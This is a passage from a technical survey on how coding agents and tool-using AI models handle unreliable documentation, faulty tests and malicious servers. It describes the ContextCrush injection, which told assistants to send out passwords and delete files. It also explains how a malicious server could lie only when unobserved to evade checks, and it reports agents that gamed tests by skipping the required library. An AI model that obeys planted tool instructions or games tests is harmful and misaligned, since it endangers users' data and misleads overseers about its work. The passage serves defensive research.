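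Even that comparison might find nothing, because the tools examine the text of the program and the danger is in the package it imports. The line `import matplotlib_safe` is valid Python. The password-reset function would probably pass too, since it is short and tidy and its flaw depends on what `size` means in a particular library. A good score from these tools is evidence against the problems they look for, but they don't check whether the documentation was correct.

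### When models don't follow correct documentation

Models can also make the opposite mistake of disregarding correct documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy, from versions released after December 2023. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before then, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek. Each model had to write a short program using the new or changed function. The researchers then ran the code with the library version that introduced the change.

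| What the model received | Programs that used the update at least partly | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

About a quarter of the programs did not use the short description, and 7% did not use the full documentation. In one case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2.0, but called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. This counts as a failure because the task was to use the new function, but the program could still have returned the right values.

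The paper emphasises that models hold on to outdated calls, but its own breakdown suggests this is a fairly small part of the problem once they have full documentation. The researchers sorted the failures that remained after they had also prompted the models to reason first and check their code. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not use the update, including 82 that left it out completely, 32 that used only the old function and 24 that mixed old and new. Even if memory caused all 138 failures in these three groups, they make up less than 5% of the programs.

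Another 781 programs used the update but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these failures, and some of those parameters may also come from a model's memory of how a function worked before the change. False assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%. Almost half of the failures were unrelated to the update and were mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes. Models had more trouble with changes to existing functions than with entirely new functions or replacements for old ones. With full documentation, 87% of programs used such a change, and 58% of those ran.

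Of the programs that used the update, 66% ran overall, and asking the models to reason and then check their code raised that to about 74%. However, a program that runs can still be wrong, and the password-reset function would have counted as a success. The models also had to be old, because a newer model might have learned the changes in training. Current models may follow new documentation more closely.

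### Too much trust and too little

Models can rely on retrieved text too much, as when they copy an insecure sample, or too little, as when they ignore `numpy.unique_values`. As with other tools, general advice can't fix both errors. Telling models to follow the documentation would leave the reset tokens too short, and telling them to rely on memory would bring back outdated calls.

The experiments suggest that models follow retrieved code most readily when it fits the request and they have no strong tendency to write something else. In 10 out of 10 programs, all three models in *CodePoisonRAG* reproduced a weakness that lets users run their own code on a server. They reproduced the unsafe loading of stored objects in only 5 out of 10. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often replaced this method with a safer one they had learned in training.

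Package names show a similar pattern, with exceptions. GPT-4o mini imported `matplotlib_safe` in 67.7% of its programs but `requstss`, a misspelling of the popular `requests` library, in only 12.5%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates for misspelled names to the models' ability to correct typos. But GPT-4o mini also imported `malware_seaborn`, an obviously suspicious name, in 53.3% of its programs for the plotting library `seaborn`.

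Models seem to rely too little on documentation that describes a small change to something familiar. This would explain why changes to existing functions were the hardest in the study by Ashik and colleagues, and why a full page with examples worked better than a short notice. The explanation is tentative because it draws on experiments that used different models and tasks. A direct test would give the same models true and false versions of the same documentation, for familiar and unfamiliar functions, much as Varlamov and colleagues did with factual questions.

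### The ContextCrush disclosure

A single documentation server can supply many coding assistants, so a bad entry can spread widely. Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated this with ContextCrush, a flaw in the documentation server Context7. The server had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Library maintainers could write "Custom Rules", instructions to help AI assistants use a library's documentation, and Context7 delivered these rules exactly as submitted. An attacker with a GitHub account could register a new library and add malicious rules.

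In the researchers' test, an assistant that looked up the library received instructions to find files containing passwords and keys, send their contents to an attacker and delete local files. Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and released a fix on 23 February. The fix cleans up the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

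The magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* gives it a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database published its record on 18 August. The record lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected but doesn't include the database's own severity score (NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026)).

ContextCrush is a case of prompt injection, in which the planted text contained instructions for the assistant and did not need to include false information about a library. False documentation could also reach assistants by the same route. Context7's tools can only read data, but they return it to assistants that may have permission to change files and run commands.

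Context7 also uses verification badges to mark trusted libraries. A badge may help a model avoid an impostor's page, but the official page can still contain unintentional mistakes. Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate signals such as popularity rankings and trust scores.

### Official documentation and the installed library

A coding assistant should read the official documentation for the exact library version the project uses. A correct page for another version can mislead as much as a faulty one. The assistant can find the version in the project's files or by querying the installed library.

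Majdoub and colleagues tested a system that combines documentation with automatic checks. It lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation and writes the program. It then compiles the code, checks that the packages can be imported and compares the calls with the documentation. If it finds a problem, the model tries again. The table shows results for 300 tasks that use fast-changing Python frameworks, first for the model given only the task and then for the system.

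| Model | Library errors, task only | Library errors, with system | Correct programs, task only | Correct programs, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 81% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 67% | 82% |
| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 61% | 77% |

The system had an advantage because it could retry, while the models alone had only one attempt. Tao and Yin's experiments with data agents showed how much a plain retry can achieve, but here the documentation seems to matter more than the extra attempts. When the researchers removed documentation retrieval and kept the other steps, DeepSeek-V3 made 177 errors, not far below the 196 it made without the system. Removing the compilation and import checks raised the count only from 114 to 132.

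In these figures, a program counted as correct if it compiled and met the library requirements. The compilation step did not run the program's own logic, so the figures don't show that the programs did what they were supposed to do. The system also didn't limit its web search to the installed version, so it could have found a page for a different version.

Another risk is that the system automatically installs missing packages after confirming that they exist in PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. A malicious package could also be in PyPI, and importing it could run the attacker's code. Restricting the assistant to a list of approved packages would prevent this. Ye and colleagues worry that such lists would make assistants favour a few popular libraries even more than they already do, but many companies would probably find that acceptable.

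To catch the wrong unit in the password-reset example, the assistant has to run the function and inspect its result:

```python
token = random_token(size=16)
len(bytes.fromhex(token))   # 2
```

According to the documentation, the token should contain 16 bytes, but it contains two. Checking the length is an independent test because the evidence comes from the installed library, not the documentation server. Confirming only that the function runs would not have revealed the discrepancy. The assistant could also read the library's built-in help, which belongs to the right version, but the faulty entry may have been copied from there, so the source code and the actual output are better evidence.

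Running the code is less effective at catching insecure samples. A download function without a folder check returns the right file for every ordinary request, and the weakness appears only when someone requests a file outside the folder. Adding security guidance to the prompt can help. In *CodePoisonRAG*, it reduced the number of programs with the weakness from 68 to 34 for Qwen, from 79 to 60 for Code Llama and from 68 to 51 for DeepSeek. The altered function was still in Code Llama's prompt in 84 of 85 cases, so the guidance appeared alongside a bad example. A test that requests a file outside the folder would expose the missing check, but someone has to think of writing that test.

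## Wrong tests and misleading test results in code repair

Coding agents write and run many of their own tests and use the results to decide whether to change their code or stop. These results can mislead an agent even when the test runner works correctly, because a test may be wrong or miss the bug.

### The repair loop

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual program repair loop, in which an agent inspects the code, proposes a patch (a set of changes), runs tests and revises the patch. They examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. A test result can be as short as "All tests passed", which is what the agent reads after a successful run in the system described in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025).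 After a failure, it reads details such as an error message and the function calls that led to it.

In an invented example, an agent has written a correct function for leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The agent then writes a wrong test:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

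assert is_leap(1900)    # wrong: 1900 was not a leap year
```

The correct function fails the incorrect test, so the agent may shorten the function to `year % 4 == 0`, which passes but introduces a bug. A weak test can also miss a bug that is already there. If the agent had started with `year % 4 == 0` and tested only 2023 and 2024, both tests would have passed, and the agent would have stopped without fixing the bug.

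The test program correctly reports whether the function gave the expected answer, so strictly speaking, neither result is a silent error. The mistake is the agent's conclusion that the code is broken or finished.

Even a fairly low error rate matters when an agent has many tests. Assume that there are ten tests, that each has a 10% chance of requiring the wrong output, and that the errors are independent. Correct code passes all ten only if none of them is wrong, so the chance that it fails at least one is:

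$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If each of ten tests has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, an agent that insists on passing every test would reject correct code about 65% of the time. Errors with a common cause, such as a misreading of the task, would be concentrated in fewer sets of tests. In the extreme case, where the ten tests are either all wrong or all right, the agent would reject correct code only 10% of the time, but that code would fail every test.

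A more tolerant rule reduces this problem but accepts more buggy code. If the agent accepted any code that passed at least eight of the ten independent tests, it would accept correct code 93% of the time. But it could also accept a function whose bug shows up in only one or two tests.

### Debugging with unreliable tests

In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) studied how models can debug programs with tests that the models write themselves. A test is useful only if its input exposes the bug and its expected output is right, and models struggled to write tests that met both conditions.

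When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests for the hardest set of programs from the task description alone, 26% of its inputs exposed the bug and 57% of its expected outputs were correct. When it saw the faulty program and tried to break it, 40% of its inputs exposed the bug, but 41% of its expected outputs were correct. In both cases, no more than 15% of the tests had both an input that exposed the bug and a correct expected output. The inputs most likely to expose a bug tend to be unusual cases, and their correct outputs are harder to work out.

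UTGen is a method for training models to write better tests. To create the training examples, a model adds bugs to correct programs. Each example pairs an input on which the correct and buggy versions give different outputs with the correct program's output. After training, 20% of the tests written by Qwen2.5 7B had both an input that exposed the bug and the correct expected output. For Qwen2.5 32B, training raised this share from 29% to 35%.

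Most tests were still flawed, so the debugging procedure, UTDebug, has two safeguards. First, the model works out each expected output eight times and keeps the most common answer, or discards the test if no answer gets about half the votes. Second, the model writes three tests in each round but uses only one as feedback. It keeps its edit only if the program then passes more of the three tests than before.

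Suppose the three leap-year tests cover 1900 (with the wrong answer), 2024 and 2100. The correct function passes two. The shortened version passes the 1900 test but fails the 2100 one, so it also passes only two, and UTDebug undoes the edit. If the third test covered 2023 instead of 2100, the shortened version would pass all three and UTDebug would keep it. The second safeguard therefore works only if another test checks the same rule correctly. Similarly, voting corrects occasional slips but not a mistake that the model makes in most of its eight attempts.

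The table shows the share of faulty programs that were correct after three rounds of debugging. People wrote the bugs in the first set, and models wrote those in the other two. The programs in the hard set passed 50% to 95% of the benchmark's tests before debugging.

| Model | Tests used for debugging | Human-written bugs | Model-written bugs | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 52.5% | 23.1% | 16.5% |
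| | Written from the description | 79.8% | 34.8% | 17.1% |
| | Aimed at the bug | 75.3% | 32.9% | 24.1% |
| | Aimed at the bug, after UTGen training | 82.9% | 37.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 79.1% | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| | Written from the description | 84.8% | 49.5% | 22.9% |
| | Aimed at the bug | 85.4% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | Aimed at the bug, after UTGen training | 88.6% | 54.2% | 45.3% |

On the hard set, UTGen's tests raised Qwen2.5 32B's repair rate by 12.4 percentage points over using no tests, and by 4.7 points over using tests aimed at the bug but generated without training. The paper's abstract presents the 12.4-point gain as an improvement over other ways of generating tests, which doesn't match the table.

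Despite both safeguards, the same model did ten points worse with tests written from the description than with no tests. Only a quarter of these tests included an input that exposed the bug, so the model probably often stopped because a faulty program had passed.

Voting was a more important safeguard than the option to undo edits. On the larger set of model-written bugs, removing voting lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score with UTGen tests from 37.5% to 26.2%, while removing the undo option lowered it to 34.4%. Every program in these experiments was faulty at the start, so the results don't show how often a wrong test leads a model to break correct code.

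### One repair agent, five sources of tests

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of that harm, from bugs in whole software projects. In its system, one agent writes a test from the bug report without seeing any patch. A program around the agents confirms that the test fails on the original code, then locks the test against changes. A second agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times if the test fails. If this agent thinks the test is wrong, it can submit a patch that still fails.

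The researchers used the same repair agent, Qwen3.5-35B, throughout and changed only the source of the tests. They counted a test as valid if it failed on the original code and passed with the official fix applied. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% |
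| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | | 69.4% |

The untrained model's tests lowered the score by 3.9 points. The loss must come mainly from tests that rejected correct patches and led the agent to break them. Weak tests can't explain it, because when the first patch passes, the system submits it unchanged, as it would have without a test. On average, revision ruined about 20 more patches than it repaired.

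Training the repair agent as well raised its score to 68.3% without tests and to 72.6% with tests from the trained test writer. This system also used more computing power than the original agent, so better tests are not the only difference.

A valid test can still cover too little. GPT-5.6's tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench Pro tasks require more behaviours to be right at once, while each generated test focuses on one.

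*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that shows how revision can favour patches that pass the available tests but are still wrong. Models repaired code in 449 tasks with the help of generated tests. Of the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After more rounds of revision, the failures rose to 64 of 251 and 71 of 198. Each model had 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only eight more correct patches for Claude and nine more for GPT-4o.

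The same review shows that tests can pass the before-and-after check and still misjudge other patches. In a benchmark of 619 tasks, the most successful setup produced tests that failed on the original code and passed on the official fix in 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9% of tasks. That standard is demanding because each task had more than 130 patches on average, and the patches were labeled correct or incorrect using official tests, which can themselves be wrong.

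### Tests that confirm the bug

Tao and colleagues hid the patch from the test writer so that a single misreading of the bug report would be less likely to affect both the patch and the tests. Their test writer still sees the faulty original code, and a model may assume that its behaviour is correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect in 11 models, testing some with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models wrote tests for 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 17 Java projects. Each method had a real bug and a known fix. The models saw either the buggy or the fixed version, and the researchers ran every test on both.

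One text-comparison method should treat the string "abc" as equal to a `StringBuilder`, an editable text object, containing "abc". The buggy version returned false because the two objects have different types. A model given this version wrote a test requiring the result to be false, so the test passes with the bug and fails once someone fixes it.

| Code the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
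|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most of the remaining tests did not involve the bug or had other faults. The percentages are small, but a model that saw the buggy code wrote on average 138 tests that confirmed a bug as correct behavior and 104 that caught one. Reasoning models wrote a larger share of confirming tests than other models (4.61% versus 2.94%). The models that caught the most bugs after seeing fixed code also tended to confirm the most bugs after seeing buggy code, perhaps because they were better at working out what the code did.

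The comparison with fixed code is partly artificial, since a developer who had the fix wouldn't need to find the bug. When the models saw neither the code nor a description of what it should do, 2.52% of their tests caught the bug, slightly less than when they saw the buggy code. But these tests caught bugs in more methods, an average of 55 compared with 45 when the models saw the buggy code.

To address this, Zhao and colleagues had the model first describe in words what the method is supposed to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. This lowered the share of confirming tests to 2.69% and raised the share that caught the bug to 4.50%. On average, the models caught bugs in 73 methods. When the buggy code stayed in the prompt next to the description, the figures barely changed, at 3.80% and 3.17%. However, the model writes the description from the buggy code, so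 it may describe the bug as a feature. A description from another source, such as the user's original request, would be a more independent check.

The effect is a risk for any agent that writes a patch and then tests it. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also lists tests that match the behavior of faulty code as a central problem for the field.

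### Weak tests in a popular benchmark

Tests written by experienced developers can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Of 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed the official tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth place.

The researchers strengthened the tests in two stages. First, they looked for code that the official fix affected but the tests never ran, and had a model write tests for it. Then, because a test can run a line of code without checking its result, they had the model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those patches.

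In one task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the official fix converts it to text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail if the password were a number.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. In 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests initially depended on details of the official fix, so they could have rejected valid alternatives. The researchers corrected these tests before counting, but the 53 tasks still accounted for almost a quarter of the rejections. Some of the corrected tests may therefore have remained too strict. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total.

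An earlier study described in Wu and colleagues' review flagged patches that behaved differently from the official fix. People examined 77 of them, judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The official tests can also be too strict. According to the review, an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified found tests that depended on one particular solution or on requirements missing from the issue description. OpenAI had selected tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so the audit doesn't show how common these problems are in the benchmark as a whole.

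The SWE-ABS results show that weak tests inflate scores. They don't show that weak tests made an agent stop too early, because the agents never saw the official tests while they worked. Whether an agent stops too early depends on how it uses the tests it runs itself.

### What agents do with test results

Lin and colleagues gave three coding agents 200 SWE-bench tasks with different limits on running code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 solved on average only 1.25 percentage points more tasks with unlimited access than when told not to run tests or project scripts, and the difference was not statistically significant. A third agent, based on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 10% of tasks either way. Across all three, 29 attempts succeeded only with unlimited access and 24 only without it.

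Claude Code ran some tests despite the ban, but a stricter version that blocked the commands on 100 of the tasks gave a similar result (63% against 67% with unlimited access). The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from running code. In *ExecCritic*, good tests added about four points and poor ones subtracted about four, so a mixture of the two could easily produce little net effect.

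The benefit was small partly because many runs gave the agent little useful information. In tasks it solved both with and without unlimited access, Claude Code ran code 164 times before its first edit. Only 80 of these runs (48.8%) produced information that could help locate the bug, such as a file name or line number. The others ended in problems such as a missing package or gave uninformative results, including "All tests passed". Even useful information rarely made a difference, because the agent usually found the right file without it.

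Claude Code changed its code after running it in 67.5% of tasks and Codex in 31.0%, an average of 49.2%. Many runs confirmed a patch that was already correct, so an unchanged patch does not necessarily mean the agent ignored a warning.

The clearest sign of weak tests comes from tasks that the agents failed both with and without unlimited access. Among those where the agent ran tests after editing, Claude Code had at least one passing run in 65 of 80 tasks and Codex in all 52, yet the official tests rejected the final patches. The Qwen agent had a passing run in only 10 of 90 such tasks. A passing run may have covered only part of the task or come before a later edit, so these figures do not measure how often the agents were falsely confident.

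Agents can also pass correct tests without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), Microsoft researchers asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The 222 tests checked how the table behaved in a demonstration app. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them.

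With access, they passed 221 or 222 tests in 11 of 12 runs. But in seven of those 11, the agent had put at least one major feature, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was missing or unused. In one run, there was no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling unused library code, which left the test results unchanged.

The tests were right about everything they checked, and the instructions required a reusable library. One set of instructions also warned agents not to treat the tests as the goal. With this warning, Claude Opus 4.7 used its library properly in all three runs, but GPT-5.5 still failed to in the two runs where it used the tests. The experiment covered only one task and a few runs, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. A developer could guard against it by checking the library separately, for example by using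 it in a second small app.

### False test output and wrong diagnoses

Sometimes the reported test result is false. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench that found faults in the program that reads the test logs. Correcting these faults changed the results for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in another version of the benchmark. In an older set of repairs to the programming language PHP, the patched software was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

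These faults affected researchers' scores, not an agent's next step. Few if any published experiments falsify the output of a test program, a compiler or a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and measure how a coding agent responds. Such an experiment could replace "All tests passed" with a believable failure message for a correct patch and count how often the agent then breaks the patch. Yang and colleagues falsified the output of a code executor, but their agents were doing calculations, not repairing software. The evidence on misleading feedback in code repair is therefore mostly indirect.

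The effect of a plausible but wrong diagnosis is better documented, although the diagnosis comes from the user, not a tool. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) adds misleading suggestions to existing tasks. For the SWE-bench tasks, a model with access to the correct fix wrote suggestions that pointed to a wrong file, change or cause, in words such as "I think the issue is in...". The rest of each task still contained what the agent needed to solve it. Terminal-Bench, the third benchmark in the table, consists of command-line tasks. Each cell shows the score without and with the suggestion.

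| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% / 68.8% | 53.8% / 37.2% | 67.4% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% / 70.8% | 53.8% / 42.8% | 68.5% / 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% / 71.4% | 61.5% / 63.0% | 67.4% / 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% / 75.5% | 71.0% / 59.5% | 67.9% / 61.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% / 64.0% | 57.5% / 48.0% | 76.5% / 58.0% |

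Scores fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The models are hard to rank on Terminal-Bench because each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the ones for Claude and GPT-5.5.

Running code helped agents recover. Agents instructed always to follow the wrong suggestion still solved 50% to 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, partly because test results led them back to the real problem. In ordinary runs that failed, agents usually accepted the suggestion early. They most often treated it as fact without examining it, and only occasionally expressed doubt before following it.

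A general warning about misleading suggestions restored more than half of the lost score for two Gemini models on Terminal-Bench and all of it for the third, but it made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Even when the researchers told Gemini 3.7 Flash exactly which suggestion was wrong, its score on SWE-bench Verified remained 7.9% below its original level, so belief in the suggestion may not explain the whole drop.

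These losses may be larger or smaller when the error comes from a tool instead of a user. An agent has a reason to defer to a user, who may know things about the project that are not in the code, but it may trust a compiler more than a person on a technical question. In Yang and colleagues' calculation tasks, models accepted a false number from their own program far more often than the same number from a user.

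## Servers that return false results on purpose

The faulty documentation server in the first example gave the same wrong unit to everyone who asked about `timeout`. A dishonest operator could give the wrong unit to one customer and the right unit to everyone else. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists false information in tool results among the ways a malicious MCP server can do harm. Deliberate errors are harder to find than accidental ones because the operator can anticipate the checks and avoid them.

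### What changes when somebody chooses the error

Suppose a company's agent asks a price server what an asset is worth before it trades. If a random fault makes 1 in 100 prices wrong, the company can find it by comparing enough answers with another source. With 300 comparisons, the chance of seeing at least one wrong price is:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

This calculation no longer holds if the operator decides when to lie. The server could quote true prices for small trades and a false one only before a large sale, and 300 comparisons on small trades would show no errors. The error could also be small enough to look like an ordinary market movement. The server can also repeat the false price if the agent asks again, and return true prices for as long as anyone is testing it.

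A server's operator may have a financial reason to return false results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce run by agents, points out that an attacker can profit from trades caused by manipulated data. For example, if a false price leads an agent to sell ten units at $2,700 each when the true price is $3,000, the agent's owner loses $3,000 and the buyer gains it.

### A price 10% too low

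In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, a server that makes an asset's price appear 10% lower than it is. They tested whether malicious servers could get into public directories, whether people would install them and whether models would then do what the attacker wanted.

For the first test, they submitted a weather server to the directories Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its code imitated a hidden malicious function but did nothing harmful, and they stated in its documentation that the server simulated an attack. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

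The researchers then built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. After the participants learned that four servers were malicious, they correctly identified an average of 1.15 of them. Only one person found all four, and eight found none. Most participants worked or studied in software or AI, so ordinary users might do worse. Fourteen relied mainly on reading the source code, which they could not do with a server that runs on somebody else's computer.

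In the last test, the researchers used malicious servers with five models. The table shows results for attacks through a tool's description, such as the price example, and the average success rate across three types of attack.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Model refused | Average success, three attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 3.3% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 3.3% | 83.3% |
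| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 10.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 28.9% |

Llama's low rate is not a sign of caution. The researchers attribute it mainly to the model's difficulty in using tools at all.

These rates do not measure how often models believe a false price. In the price example, the tool's description contained a planted instruction to lower the price, so the model itself introduced the error. The rates also cover other goals, such as stealing private data. A dishonest operator could instead return the lower price directly, which would give the model no instruction to refuse. Models would probably accept that price even more often, since they don't know today's price. Claude Opus 5 likewise had no prior knowledge of the made-up colour codes in Bronder's tests, and it often repeated false ones.

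Newer models are still vulnerable to malicious servers. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on ten malicious servers from a test suite called MCP-Artifact, the name Song and colleagues gave their published materials. Without a defence, 60% to 70% of the servers succeeded in their attacks.

### Financial advice from manipulated data

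Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, replayed 23-turn financial advice conversations with ten users. In each turn, the agent could look up market data and news before recommending three to five stocks from a list of ten. Each model went through every conversation twice, once with true data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation reversed the stocks' risk scores, so speculative stocks looked safe, and changed other figures and headlines to match.

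The researchers counted a turn as a violation if the agent recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user. Let $T$ be the number of turns, $\hat{y}_t$ the list recommended in turn $t$, $r_p$ the true risk score of stock $p$ and $b$ the highest score that suits the user:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{p \in \hat{y}_t} r_p > b\right]$$

With manipulated data, the violation rate was 65% to 93% across seven models. A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, reports 65% to 99% across eight models. These rates overstate the effect of the manipulation, because the seven models already had violation rates of 46% to 78% with true data. There were only ten stocks to choose from, and one unsuitable stock was enough to count as a violation. The average number of points by which the riskiest recommended stock exceeded the user's limit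 rose by 0.13 to 0.48 on a risk scale of 1 to 5.

Developers often judge such agents by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a ranked list agrees with an expert ranking. In this study, the expert ranking did not account for the user's risk tolerance, so the researchers added a version of the score that gives no credit for unsuitable stocks. Each cell shows the score with true data, then with manipulated data.

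| Model | Standard score | Score without credit for unsuitable stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 / 0.632 | 0.278 / 0.272 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 / 0.700 | 0.384 / 0.305 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 / 0.707 | 0.383 / 0.218 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 / 0.673 | 0.505 / 0.298 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 / 0.722 | 0.508 / 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 / 0.727 | 0.443 / 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 / 0.723 | 0.467 / 0.290 |

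The standard score barely changed, and for four models it went up. A company that monitored only this score would not have noticed the manipulation. The stricter score fell by 2% to 43%. The paper reports larger drops of 26% to 49%, but its calculation excludes every turn in which the agent scored zero with true data, so any improvements in those turns are left out.

The agents' explanations gave users little warning. When agents cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated value 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used safe-investment language for high-risk stocks in 69% of turns, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-7B.

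Anyone with a second list of risk scores would notice the complete reversal, so the researchers also tried changes of at most one point, which their monitor didn't flag. With these small changes, Claude's violation rate was 94%, about the same as with the full manipulation. A second measure, which compares the order and content of two lists of recommendations, gives weaker evidence that small changes matter. The difference was 0.233 for the small changes and 0.176 when only the headlines were false, but two sessions with true data already differed by 0.174 to 0.230 for Claude and the other models that the researchers reached through online services.

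### Why noticing the manipulation did not help

The researchers tried several remedies. When they asked the agent to verify its own recommendation, it reread the same manipulated data. *When Tools Silently Lie* found a similar problem with corrupted checks. Changing the model's internal activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

A third remedy checked the data against what the model had learned in training. A model may know how risky a well-known stock generally is, even though it can't know today's price. With one leading model, this check flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. Without the check, Claude Sonnet had noticed a problem in only about 2% of turns, and it still made the same recommendations in those turns.

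So detection was not the main obstacle. The agent still had to produce a list of stocks, and the manipulated figures were the most detailed information it had. A warning doesn't supply the right risk score or prevent the agent from using the wrong one. The agents in Yang and colleagues' study also often noticed a conflict but still gave the false answer.

*Sell Me This Stock* recommends checking suitability against a data source that the agent cannot influence. A separate program could look up each recommended stock in that source and remove any that exceed the user's limit. This would work even if the agent suspected nothing, as long as the source was accurate and the program had the user's real limit.

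Existing trading systems don't seem to have this kind of protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 systems from academic research and finds none that validates data end to end. Systems that continuously take in market data are especially exposed, and those allowed to place orders could do the most damage.

### Why instruction filters miss false data

Many defences against malicious tool results were built to stop prompt injection. Some scan a result for text that looks like a command. Others train the model to treat everything a tool returns as data rather than instructions. Others check whether the agent's next action still fits the user's request.

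A false price of $2,700 gets past all of these because it really is data. If the user asked the agent to sell when the price falls below $2,800, selling also follows the user's request. A filter could in principle have caught the planted instructions in ContextCrush, but it would need the true price to catch the false one.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran tests with non-malicious tools that passed on an attacker's text. Disguised data succeeded in up to 50% of attempts against defences that kept the success rate of planted instructions to 0.7% or less.

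### How MCPShield vets a server

Zhou and colleagues propose MCPShield, a defensive layer between the agent and its MCP servers. It uses the agent's own model at three stages to judge whether a server is safe.

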